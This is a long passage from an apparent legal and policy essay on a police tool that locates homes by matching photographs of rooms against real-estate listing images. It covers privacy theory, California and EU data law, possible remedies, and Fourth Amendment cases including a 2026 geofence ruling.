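Every feature has changed, so the search is suspect. The second step is to ask whether it serves the purposes of the original setting or broader moral and political values. Searching for the friend doesn't help people sell houses. It could still be justified by those broader values if the friend were a kidnapped child, but it would be much harder to defend if the friend owed a parking fine.

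The theory suits the cases of the buyer and the tenant because, under it, neither the seller's agreement nor the tenant's lack of agreement determines whether a flow of information is acceptable.

Diamantis doubts that it would protect people in court. A judge would have to weigh values such as security, freedom and efficiency with no set ranking, and each side could describe the setting in its own favour. The buyer would compare the listing to an open house, where strangers walk through for an afternoon and then leave. The developer would compare it to a newspaper archive, where anyone, including a police officer, can look up an old advertisement. Both comparisons are reasonable. Diamantis also warns that once a practice survives a legal challenge, it can become normal. If police departments searched homes this way for ten years, a judge might well conclude that people had come to expect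 it.

A further difficulty is that data can escape the norms of contextual integrity when they appear to have no meaning. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates as an example. An embedding, which here is a list of 256 numbers that a network computed from a photograph of a living room, seems even less meaningful than coordinates until someone compares it with another embedding.

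### Combining harmless pictures

Nissenbaum (1998) quotes the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who predicted in 1985 that the revolution would lie "in analyzing the information that is already willingly shared" and did not expect television cameras in bedrooms.

A room search fits this description well, because neither the listing nor the tenant's post locates anyone until a computer combines them. Nobody could have consented to that combination, since the seller had never heard of the friend and the tenant may never have seen the listing.

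The US Supreme Court recognised in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, that aggregating public records can affect people's privacy. Reporters had asked for the FBI's summaries of individuals' criminal histories and argued that nobody had a privacy interest in them because the underlying records were public. The court saw a vast difference between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Solove and Hartzog cite the case as evidence that making something public does not end a person's privacy interest in it.

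The case is of limited help to the buyer and the tenant, because it allowed the government to withhold a compilation but did not stop private companies from making their own. The FBI's summaries also gathered many records about one person, while a collection of listings may hold only what Zillow once did about the Ohio house, 25 pictures and an address. The developer could therefore say that it has compiled nothing new about anyone, although the collection can be used to find people because the same index holds millions of other homes.

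Individual consent is a poor way to control a tool like Raven, because if the collection covers 10 million homes, removing one leaves the tool practically as useful as before. The removal matters a great deal to whoever lives there, but one person's refusal doesn't affect whether the tool exists.

### The case for using the pictures

Business groups argued for the free use of public information in 2026, when they opposed a bill to narrow an exemption in California's privacy law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), they argued that a person's privacy interest shrinks once information lawfully becomes public, while everyone else's interest in using it grows, and that people who want to limit the audience can do so before the information becomes public. They also argued that a business cannot investigate how every piece of information became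 public years earlier, and that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information.

The argument that posting a listing amounts to consent is strong against the seller, who could have kept the listing off the internet and chose the larger audience. It is much weaker against the buyer, because only the seller could have limited the audience in 2018. Even if the buyer had made removal a condition of the offer, that would not have removed earlier copies. The tenant had no such opportunity. Property sales are generally on public record, so it is not so difficult to find out whose home a picture now shows.

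Much of the debate about scraping for the police concerns Clearview AI, which collected more than three billion images to build a face-recognition tool. A picture of an empty living room, by contrast, identifies nobody. People can't replace their faces, which go everywhere with them, but they can redecorate, move house or avoid posting pictures of their rooms. California's law makes a similar distinction. Biometric information, such as a faceprint, does not count as publicly available if a business collected it without the person's knowledge, and the law's definition of biometric information does not include rooms.

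On the other hand, a room search returns a place where someone can be found, while a face search may return only a name. According to Lawfare, people-search companies have sold profiles that include home addresses for as little as $0.95, and abusers have bought them to stalk, assault and murder people. Restricting a tool to the police should make it safer, but Van Buren was a police sergeant when he took money to look up a number plate. A collection of rooms probably intrudes less than a collection of faces for most people most of the time, but it could be more dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

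**An officer could look at the same pages.** EFF has argued that scraping is just automated browsing, which records what a human visitor could have written down. If an officer may look at one Zillow listing, it is hard to see why looking at ten thousand should be wrong.

Solove and Hartzog answer that scraping is so cheap and easy that the risk becomes different in kind. The scale of home listings supports their point. Ten million homes with 25 pictures each make 250 million pictures. At one second per picture, an officer working 2,000 hours a year would need about 35 years to look at them all, and would have to start again for the next case. No police department would do this by hand, so the tool does not replace any existing practice.

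EFF's comparison works much better for a small area. An officer who knew that the friend was in a neighbourhood of 200 homes could look through all 5,000 pictures in under an hour and a half, if they were still online. Doing the same for a county of 100,000 homes would take about four months. A search limited to a few streets saves the police time on something they could do anyway, while a national search gives them a new power. Even the local search does more than browsing could if the collection includes pictures that owners have since taken down.

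Copying at scale is objectionable when the information copied can locate a person, but scale alone doesn't make it so. In *Unfair Collection*, Parks (2022) describes a New York software engineer who scraped vaccination websites in 2021 and published the open appointments. This was automated bulk copying, but it revealed nothing about anyone. Solove and Hartzog also accept that search engines, journalists and researchers need to scrape, and they oppose a complete ban.

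The search may rescue someone. Suppose police have a photograph of a child being abused in an ordinary bedroom, and no other lead. A listing from five years ago shows the same window and crooked wardrobe door. It would be perverse to leave the child there because the seller, or a later buyer, had never agreed to the comparison. Consent is also a strange requirement when the person in control of the house may be the abuser. A tool that worked for homes could help police find children whom Europol's appeals and hotel matching cannot.

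Few people would value the privacy of an old kitchen photograph above that. CSPRA, a coalition that campaigns for access to public records, makes the broader claim in *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) that such data helps protect vulnerable people and enforce the law. CSPRA has an interest in making this claim because it opposed the California bill, but the claim is plausible.

Solove and Hartzog would relax privacy protections for emergencies and for police investigations that follow due process. But they want anyone who claims that scraping will "keep people safe" to have evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. For Raven, that evidence would have to show that the tool finds victims whom other methods miss, and how often it sends officers to the wrong address. No such evidence is available.

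The rescue argument supports collecting pictures of a great many homes, because nobody can know in advance which house a child will be in, but it does not support searching them for everyone the police would like to find. It is unclear which kinds of cases Raven's customers use it for. The argument for the tool is strong if they are mostly child abuse and trafficking, but if they are mostly unpaid fines, the need to rescue children does not justify most of the searches.

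### How state laws treat public information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to see, correct and delete information that businesses hold about them, and to stop its sale. It doesn't apply in Ohio, so suppose the house is in Sacramento.

The law's definition of personal information is broad enough to include a photograph of a room stored with an address. It covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household, and it mentions postal addresses, visual information and image files. It also includes "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. A developer who deleted the pictures but kept the embeddings and addresses would probably still hold personal information.

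The law then exempts information that is publicly available. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the board of California's privacy agency, there are three categories:

- information from government records
- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public
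- information that the person disclosed to someone else, who then made it available, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience

The seller's pictures clearly fall within the exemption, because the seller gave them to an agent to publish. The buyer made nothing available and disclosed nothing to an agent. A developer would therefore have to argue that Zillow counts as widely distributed media, or at least that the developer reasonably believed it did. That argument could well succeed, since Zillow exists to show listings to the public. The same argument would apply to the tenant.

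The exemption used to be much narrower. When California enacted the law in 2018, the exemption covered only government records used for a purpose compatible with the one for which the government kept them, so listing photographs would not have qualified. In 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened other privacy rights but added the two further categories to the exemption.

Senate Bill 435 would have removed the third category and the words about a business's reasonable belief. Mahoney recommended that the agency support it, because people who share information for one purpose rarely expect others to use it for another. An Assembly committee held the bill in August 2026. The bill would have done little for the buyer, because it left the wording on widely distributed media in place. Solove and Hartzog prefer an earlier California proposal, which would have removed information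 scraped in bulk from the exemption. That proposal would have helped the buyer and the tenant, but only if the developer scraped the pictures rather than licensing them.

Other states define public information differently, and the buyer's position changes with the wording.

| Law | Public information it exempts | Likely result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Government records, and information that the person, the media or sometimes a third party made public | Exempt if Zillow counts as widely distributed media |
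| Connecticut | Government records, and information that the person or the media made public | Depends on whether Zillow counts as media |
| Colorado | Government records, and information that the person made public | Probably protected, because the buyer published nothing |
| GDPR | No general exemption | Protected if the picture counts as the buyer's personal data |

Even without the exemption, California's law would have gaps. It regulates businesses that are above a certain size or trade in personal information, but not police departments. Its ordinary right of deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person asking, and the developer collected nothing from the buyer. Its stricter rules for "precise geolocation" apply only to data derived from a device. An address found by matching two photographs of a fireplace probably doesn't count, although it is far more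 precise than the 1,850-foot radius in the definition.

In Ohio, the buyer might do better under federal law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that cause substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The buyer and tenant had no way to avoid the copying. Solove and Hartzog think the commission has the power to treat scraping as unfair but doubt that it has the political strength to do so. The commission would also have to decide that being easy to find is a substantial injury, and weigh that injury against the benefit to any victims rescued with the tool's help.

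### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for using personal data, even if the data is public. These include consent and a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves lifts only the extra restrictions on sensitive data, such as health information. It would not cover pictures of the buyer's home anyway, because the seller made them public.

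A scraper would probably have to rely on legitimate interest, since it cannot ask millions of people for consent. The Dutch data protection authority says that scraping personal data almost always breaks the GDPR, and that making money is not by itself a legitimate interest. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. The developer of a geolocation tool could argue that empty rooms are less sensitive than the faces Clearview collected, and that helping the police is a better reason than profit.

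Parks emphasises another difference: the GDPR requires scrapers to notify people whose data they collect, even if the data was public. Companies often object that they don't know how to reach everyone, and lawyers disagree about whether a general notice on the company's website is enough. That objection would seem weak from a company with a database of home addresses, since it could send a letter to each one. The letters would reach the current buyers or tenants, who are the people most likely to want them.

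Parks argues that California should adopt similar rules, depending on whether a scraper collects information in bulk, does so commercially, and can make the information anonymous. A tool for locating homes could not make its photographs anonymous, because it has to link each one to an address.

### Remedies for people who never posted the picture

An opt-out would let people tell the developer to leave their home out of the collection. The seller has little reason to use one, while the buyer does but would first have to learn that the tool exists. The tenant might not qualify if the developer accepted requests only from owners, as Zillow does for removing photographs. A useful opt-out would therefore have to accept proof of residence as well. It should also be free, because Parks describes companies that scrape police booking photographs and charge people large fees to remove them.

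An abuser who owns a house could opt out to hide a victim. Opting out can also shift the risk to the neighbours, because if the right house is missing from the collection, a similar house on the same street may come first in the results.

California has a system that lets a resident send one request to every registered data broker to delete the information it already holds about them. A data broker is a company that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers must check the system at least every 45 days and then have another 45 to act, so a request could take about three months. Unlike the ordinary right of deletion, the system covers information that the broker got from somebody else, and the buyer and tenant need that coverage. But Mahoney notes that the system uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so the exemption for public information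 limits it too.

A better rule might be to delete a home's pictures automatically whenever the property changes hands, which a developer could track through public sales records. The Ohio pictures would then have been deleted in 2018 without anyone having to ask. The tenant would also benefit, until the landlord advertised the house again. But the tool would lose its pictures of many homes, including some where an old listing is the only record of a room that matters to an investigation.

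Licensing would ensure that somebody agreed to the use, and might pay photographers or websites for it, but the buyer and tenant would get nothing. Solove and Hartzog warn that making consent the test for scraping could simply move the trade into private deals between companies that leave out the people concerned. Still, Zillow could use a licence to require, for example, that a developer delete any picture an owner removes from its site, something the buyer cannot require alone.

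Limits on purpose leave the pictures in the collection but restrict what they can be searched for. The hotel system's managers already do this by offering it only to a centre that works on cases involving minors. The same rule for homes would protect the buyer, the tenant and the friend without any of them having to know about the tool, prove where they live or send a request. Police could also still use the tool to look for the abused child, whatever the owner of the house wanted.

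| Remedy | Who has to act | Buyer | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The resident or owner | Works if the buyer knows about the tool | Works only if tenants may apply |
| Deletion on request | The resident | Removes existing copies, if the law covers them | The same, though a new listing could replace them |
| Expiry after a sale | The developer | Removes the seller's pictures | Helps until the landlord advertises again |
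| Licensing | The copyright owner or website | No direct benefit | No direct benefit |
| Limits on purpose | The developer and the police | Prevents most searches | Prevents most searches |

Purpose limits are the most promising of these, but they depend on people following them. A dishonest officer could still misuse the pictures, a hacker could still steal them, and lawmakers might add new purposes after every shocking crime. A law aimed at developers could also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred companies from selling data on doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing but allowed its sale for other uses. A law that let companies use listing photographs to value homes but not to find people might have the same weakness. A state could avoid much of this problem by restricting its own police instead. If Ohio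 allowed searches only for missing children and trafficking victims, officers looking for the tenant's friend over an unpaid fine would have to find the address some other way.

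## What limits apply when police run the search

Without a state law of that kind, the main limit on the Ohio police would be the Fourth Amendment. It covers only what the law counts as a search, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. An officer who looks up a restaurant on Google, for example, has not carried out a search in the legal sense. The police generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate to carry out a search in that sense. If looking something up doesn't count as one, the Fourth Amendment lets them do it to anyone, for any reason.

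### What counts as a search

Early courts mostly asked whether officers had trespassed on private property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967). Agents had eavesdropped on a caller through a device on the outside of a telephone booth, and the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the caller even though the agents never entered the booth. Under the test that came out of *Katz*, officers conduct a search when they intrude on something a person expected to keep private, if society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A physical trespass can still count as a search.

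The third-party doctrine limits this test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips the bank kept. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the telephone numbers a subscriber dialled. The court reasoned that both customers, by voluntarily giving the information to a company, had taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

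The third-party doctrine concerns what people give up by sharing their own information. The seller gave the listing photographs to an agent to show to everybody, but the buyer and tenant in Ohio shared nothing with the agent. The police would do better to argue that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a picture that anyone can look at.

### Looking into a home: *Kyllo*

The leading case on using technology to learn about the inside of a home is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Indoor growing usually requires powerful, hot lamps, so in 1992 the agents scanned the building from a car with a thermal imager. Part of it was much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and utility bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

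The court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Under Justice Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about a home's interior that they could otherwise have learnt only by going in, at least if the technology is not in general public use. It didn't matter that the imager showed only warm patches on a roof and a wall, because in a home "all details are intimate details".

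A room search also concerns the inside of a home, but it fits this rule badly. An officer using a tool like Raven only compares two photographs, whereas the agents in Oregon measured heat coming from Kyllo's house. The majority and the dissent in Kyllo agreed that drawing an inference is not by itself a search. The police could also have seen the Ohio fireplace without going in, because the listing agent had published a picture of it.

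The words "general public use" in *Kyllo* create another problem for the tenant. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that anyone could rent a thermal imager by calling a toll-free number. He thought it perverse that privacy protection would shrink as intrusive equipment became more common. If ordinary people can soon find houses by giving a photograph to a general-purpose AI agent, a court might decide that *Kyllo* no longer restricts the police from doing the same.

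*United States v. Karo* (1984) is more useful to the tenant. Officers used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to work out that a can of ether was inside a private house. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the officers had to infer where the can was. A match between the tenant's post and the 2018 listing similarly places a particular person in a particular home. However, the beeper revealed the can's location without the occupants' knowledge, whereas the tenant chose to publish the picture.

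### Phone records: *Carpenter*

Mobile phone companies keep records of which masts a phone connects to. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies obtained these records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion for the 5–4 majority, according to Inside Privacy.

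The court declined to apply the third-party doctrine for two reasons. Location records reveal far more about a person than cheques or dialled numbers do, and people don't really choose to share them, because modern life practically requires a phone. The court was also troubled that police could retrace anyone's past movements, including those of people who had not been suspects when the phone company made the records. Lawfare connects the decision to mosaic theory, the idea that data collected over time can reveal much more than any one item.

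A match to a listing gives the police one location rather than a week of movements. After *Carpenter*, they could have argued that a single location was too little to matter, because the Supreme Court had left that question open and didn't answer it until eight years later.

### Two hours of location data: *Chatrie*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a robbery in May 2019, when a gunman took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police could not identify him, but he had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones in a marked area at a given time. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which included a church.

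The warrant went to Google, whose Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Users had to turn the feature on. Google released the data in three steps.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere over two hours, without names | 9 |
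| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the location data, and was sentenced to 141 months, according to a summary for federal defence lawyers, *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). The trial judge thought the warrant was unlawful but allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The full Fourth Circuit split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

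On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the Location History data was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, said that the reasons in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly here. Location History took about 720 readings a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone records, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could use it to reconstruct anyone's past movements with almost no effort. Users also treated it as a personal journal that they could consult and edit, so it was more their own than a phone company's records were.

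The government replied that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan answered that two hours could include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on an intrusion going too far. Officers also cannot know in advance what they will find. The small amount of data was less reassuring because the police could choose those two hours from a database of nearly everything a user had done.

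The government also argued that Chatrie had opted in, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. In the prompt, Google did not explain how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, so treating every opt-in as a surrender of privacy would leave very little protected.

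The court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

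In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution and gives judges no way to tell which expectations of privacy are reasonable. He would ask whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", which he reads in the Fourth Amendment to mean personal property. Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete the data, and Google's terms called it his information. Gorsuch argued that storing the data with Google did not make it any less Chatrie's, just as handing car keys to a valet does not give away the car.

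In dissent, Justice Alito thought the court should not have decided the case, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep Chatrie in prison whatever the court decided. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. On the main question, Alito argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google, just as the customer in *Miller* had given records to a bank. The data covered two hours instead of a week, centred on a public place, and came from a feature most people did not use. He also rejected the property argument, because people do not own historical facts about where they have been. Even if Chatrie had recorded his movements in a private memoir, in Alito's view, police could have asked its proofreader whether he was at the credit union.

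Justices Thomas and Barrett joined parts of this dissent. Barrett added that she did not disagree with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had given up his privacy in data about his public movements.

Alito's best point is that the majority gives little guidance on where protection ends. Bank records can reveal as much as location data, yet *Miller* still leaves them unprotected, and he asks what will happen to Amazon purchases and Google searches. Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026), reads the ruling as placing at least three limits on the third-party doctrine. The doctrine might not apply to an exhaustive record of someone's life, and probably doesn't apply to data people share as an indispensable part of daily life or regard as their own. Solove thinks the court is narrowing the doctrine so far that it will rarely apply. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment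 Searches* (2026) adds that the ruling does not settle when people have truly shared their information, and it restricts the police, not the companies that hold the data.

### Would comparing listing photographs be a search?

No court is known to have ruled on this, so the argument below is based on the cases above. The table lists the main differences between the data in *Chatrie* and a room search in the Ohio case.

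| | Location History | Room search |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the record | Google, from the user's phone | The seller's agent, and later the tenant |
| Who could see it | The user and Google | Anyone who opened the listing or the post |
| What it recorded | A person's movements | A room on two different days |
| What the police learn | Where a user went over two hours | Which home a picture shows, and perhaps who was there |
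| Who controlled it | The user | The tenant controlled only the post |

The argument against protection is that everything the police used was public. *Katz* denies protection to what people knowingly expose to the public, even in their own homes. The agent exposed the rooms in 2018, and the tenant exposed the sofa and fireplace in 2026. Comparing the two looks like an inference that *Kyllo* allows. The listing also doesn't record anyone's movements, and it would be the same if the tenant had never moved in.

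The tenant also did not use the listing as a diary, the way people used Location History. Gorsuch's theory would help the tenant even less, because the tenant had no right to edit or delete the listing or to keep anyone from seeing it.

The argument for protection is that the search turns a picture of somebody on a sofa into knowledge of which home that person was in and, if the post has a date, roughly when. In *Chatrie*, Kagan relied on *Karo* for the point that officers carry out a search when they use technology to find out whether someone is in a private home at a particular time. The seller provided the listing to attract a buyer, and the tenant posted a picture of a friend, but neither was telling anyone where the friend was.

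A court could also look at the whole collection instead of the one listing the police used. Kagan gave weight to the fact that earlier officers could not have reconstructed people's movements so easily. Those officers also could not have looked through pictures of every home in the country.

Under current law, the argument against protection seems stronger, at least when the listing is still online and the post was public. It gets weaker if the collection includes pictures that owners have taken down, or pictures from an MLS feed that the public never saw, because police could no longer say that anyone could have looked at them. It would also get weaker if officers ran every indoor picture someone had posted over five years through Raven. The results would be a partial record of that person's visits to other people's homes, which is much closer to *Carpenter*.

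It may also matter who built the collection. The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to a company that copies photographs for its own reasons, but it does apply when a private party acts as an agent of the government. A developer who copied all the listings in a town at the request of the local police would be more likely to count as an agent than one who already had them.

### Where the query photograph came from

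The police also need a lawful way to get the picture they submit. If a victim or a victim's family hands it over, they have consented to the police looking at it. The person whose bedroom it shows might still object to the comparison with listings. Even if a court treated that comparison as a search, the police could probably run it without a warrant while a child was in danger, because the U.S. Supreme Court left the emergency exception in place.

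Police don't need a warrant to look at a suspect's public post. If the suspect limited the post to friends, one of them could show it to the police, since people generally take the risk that those they confide in will talk. Getting the post from the company that stores it would be harder. Kagan listed photographs with emails and calendars as material that users reasonably see as their own, even on Google's servers, so police should expect to need a warrant for pictures the user kept private.

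In Ohio, the person the police want is the tenant's friend, who did not post the picture. Defendants generally cannot object to a search that violated somebody else's rights. The friend would therefore find it hard to challenge how the police got the tenant's photograph, or their use of a listing for a house the friend was only visiting.

Different limits apply to a picture on a seized phone. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, and the warrant must describe what they may look for. If it covers only messages about a drug sale in March, officers may exceed it by taking a holiday photograph from the phone and searching for the room it shows. They may not need to search for the room, because a picture still on the phone that took it often includes the coordinates of where it was taken.

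### From a lead to a warrant

A lead doesn't have to meet any legal standard of proof. If the tool suggests the house in Ohio, an officer can look up who owns it, check which cars are registered there and look at the front from the street. These checks do the residents little harm if the match is wrong.

To enter the house, police generally need a search warrant. A magistrate must first find probable cause, which means a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime is in that particular place. The U.S. Supreme Court has declined to define this as a percentage. But if only about 4% of the candidates were right, as in the invented calculation for a national search, a match alone would clearly not be enough. It could help support a warrant if other evidence also pointed to the house, much as the magistrate in *Kyllo* had tips and utility bills as well as the scan.

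EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, criticises judges who approve geofence warrants after finding only that a crime probably happened at a certain place and time. That finding does not show why police should examine each person who was nearby. A magistrate could make a similar mistake with a room search by accepting that the photograph is evidence of a serious crime but overlooking how weakly it is linked to any one of the ten houses on the list.

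A correct match may still be out of date. The tenant could have posted an old picture, or the friend could have left the next morning. Under *Steagald v. United States* (1981), police who have a warrant to arrest the friend also need a search warrant to enter the tenant's home and look for the friend, unless somebody consents or there is an emergency.

If a court decided that the room search was unlawful, it would ask whether the remaining evidence justified the warrant, as the Supreme Court told the trial court to do in *Kyllo*. A lease in the right name might be enough, but the defence could try to exclude that too if the officers looked for it only because the tool had given them the address.

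Excluding evidence helps only people on trial, not a family whose house the police search by mistake. The family might sue, but only after the search.

### What the judge and the defence need to know

Judges may not spend long on an application. TeachPrivacy quotes a study of warrant reviews in which judges eventually approved 98%, with a median review time of three minutes. An officer's sworn statement should therefore describe the weaknesses of a match where the judge will see them. "Software located the photograph at this address" could be true and still be very misleading. The judge needs to know:

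- how many homes the tool returned, and how close their scores were
- how often it is wrong with similar pictures, including when the right home is not in the collection
- which fixed features match, which don't, and whether nearby houses have the same ones
- when both photographs were taken, and where the address came from
- what evidence would point to the house without the match

The defence needs all of this, along with the original photograph, the full list of results, the software version and the listing photograph. If the developer has deleted the listing photograph and kept only its embedding, an expert has nothing to compare with the room.

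Omitting a fact from a warrant application can decide whether the evidence is admissible. Under the good-faith exception, courts usually admit what police find with a warrant even if the warrant proves defective. The exception does not apply if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate, if the magistrate rubber-stamped the application, or if the application offered so little evidence that no reasonable officer would have relied on it. An officer who knew that nine other houses had scored about as well, and did not tell the magistrate, would run a considerable risk of having the evidence excluded.

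All this assumes that the defence finds out about the search. If police use a match only as a lead and then build their case on property records and surveillance, the warrant application may not mention the tool at all. Nobody could then challenge how police used it, and the developer would never learn about the tool's mistakes through the courts.

### Rules that don't need a court ruling

Legislatures can restrict a police tool whether or not its use counts as a search. In his dissent, Alito wrote that even after *Katz*, the court had recognised that legislatures were mainly responsible for regulating new methods of investigation. EPIC, which welcomed the ruling he opposed, also wants policymakers to set rules. Laws on other kinds of surveillance offer several models for such rules.

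| Existing law | What it requires | A similar rule for room searches |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act (1968) | A judge's order, for listed crimes, after other methods have failed or seem unlikely to work | National searches only for listed crimes, when ordinary methods are not enough |
| Maryland's law on DNA collection | Limits on how the state may use the records | No use of the photographs for unrelated investigations |
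| Maryland's face-recognition law (2024) | Evidence besides the match before police have probable cause, and disclosure to the defence | The same |
| California's law on number-plate readers (2015) | A record of who looked up what, when and why | A log of every photograph, result and purpose |

Maryland's face-recognition law is probably the best model, because it addresses the same problem, software that returns people or places that merely look right. Requiring other evidence would stop an officer from treating the first result as an answer, and requiring disclosure would reveal leads that never appear in a warrant application.

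Search logs are easy to keep, but they do little to prevent misuse unless someone checks them. Van Buren, the Georgia sergeant, was allowed to use the number-plate database and could have typed a plausible reason into any form that asked for one. To catch such misuse, an auditor would have to choose searches at random and check that each one belonged to a real case.

Companies can also impose limits. Google designed the three-step process in *Chatrie* with law enforcement, and it kept police from getting more data on ten of the 19 people by insisting on a shorter list. Raven's developer could require a case number, restrict each search to a county, or refuse searches for minor offences. But a company can drop such rules at any time, and one that sells to police has a reason to keep them loose.

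A legislature could also require a warrant for national searches but let officers search a few streets without one, since they could look through that many listings by hand. The law would need an exception for emergencies. Under the Wiretap Act, officers in certain emergencies can start listening without a court order if they apply for one within 48 hours. A similar rule would let police with a photograph of an abused child search the whole country immediately and apply for a warrant within 48 hours.
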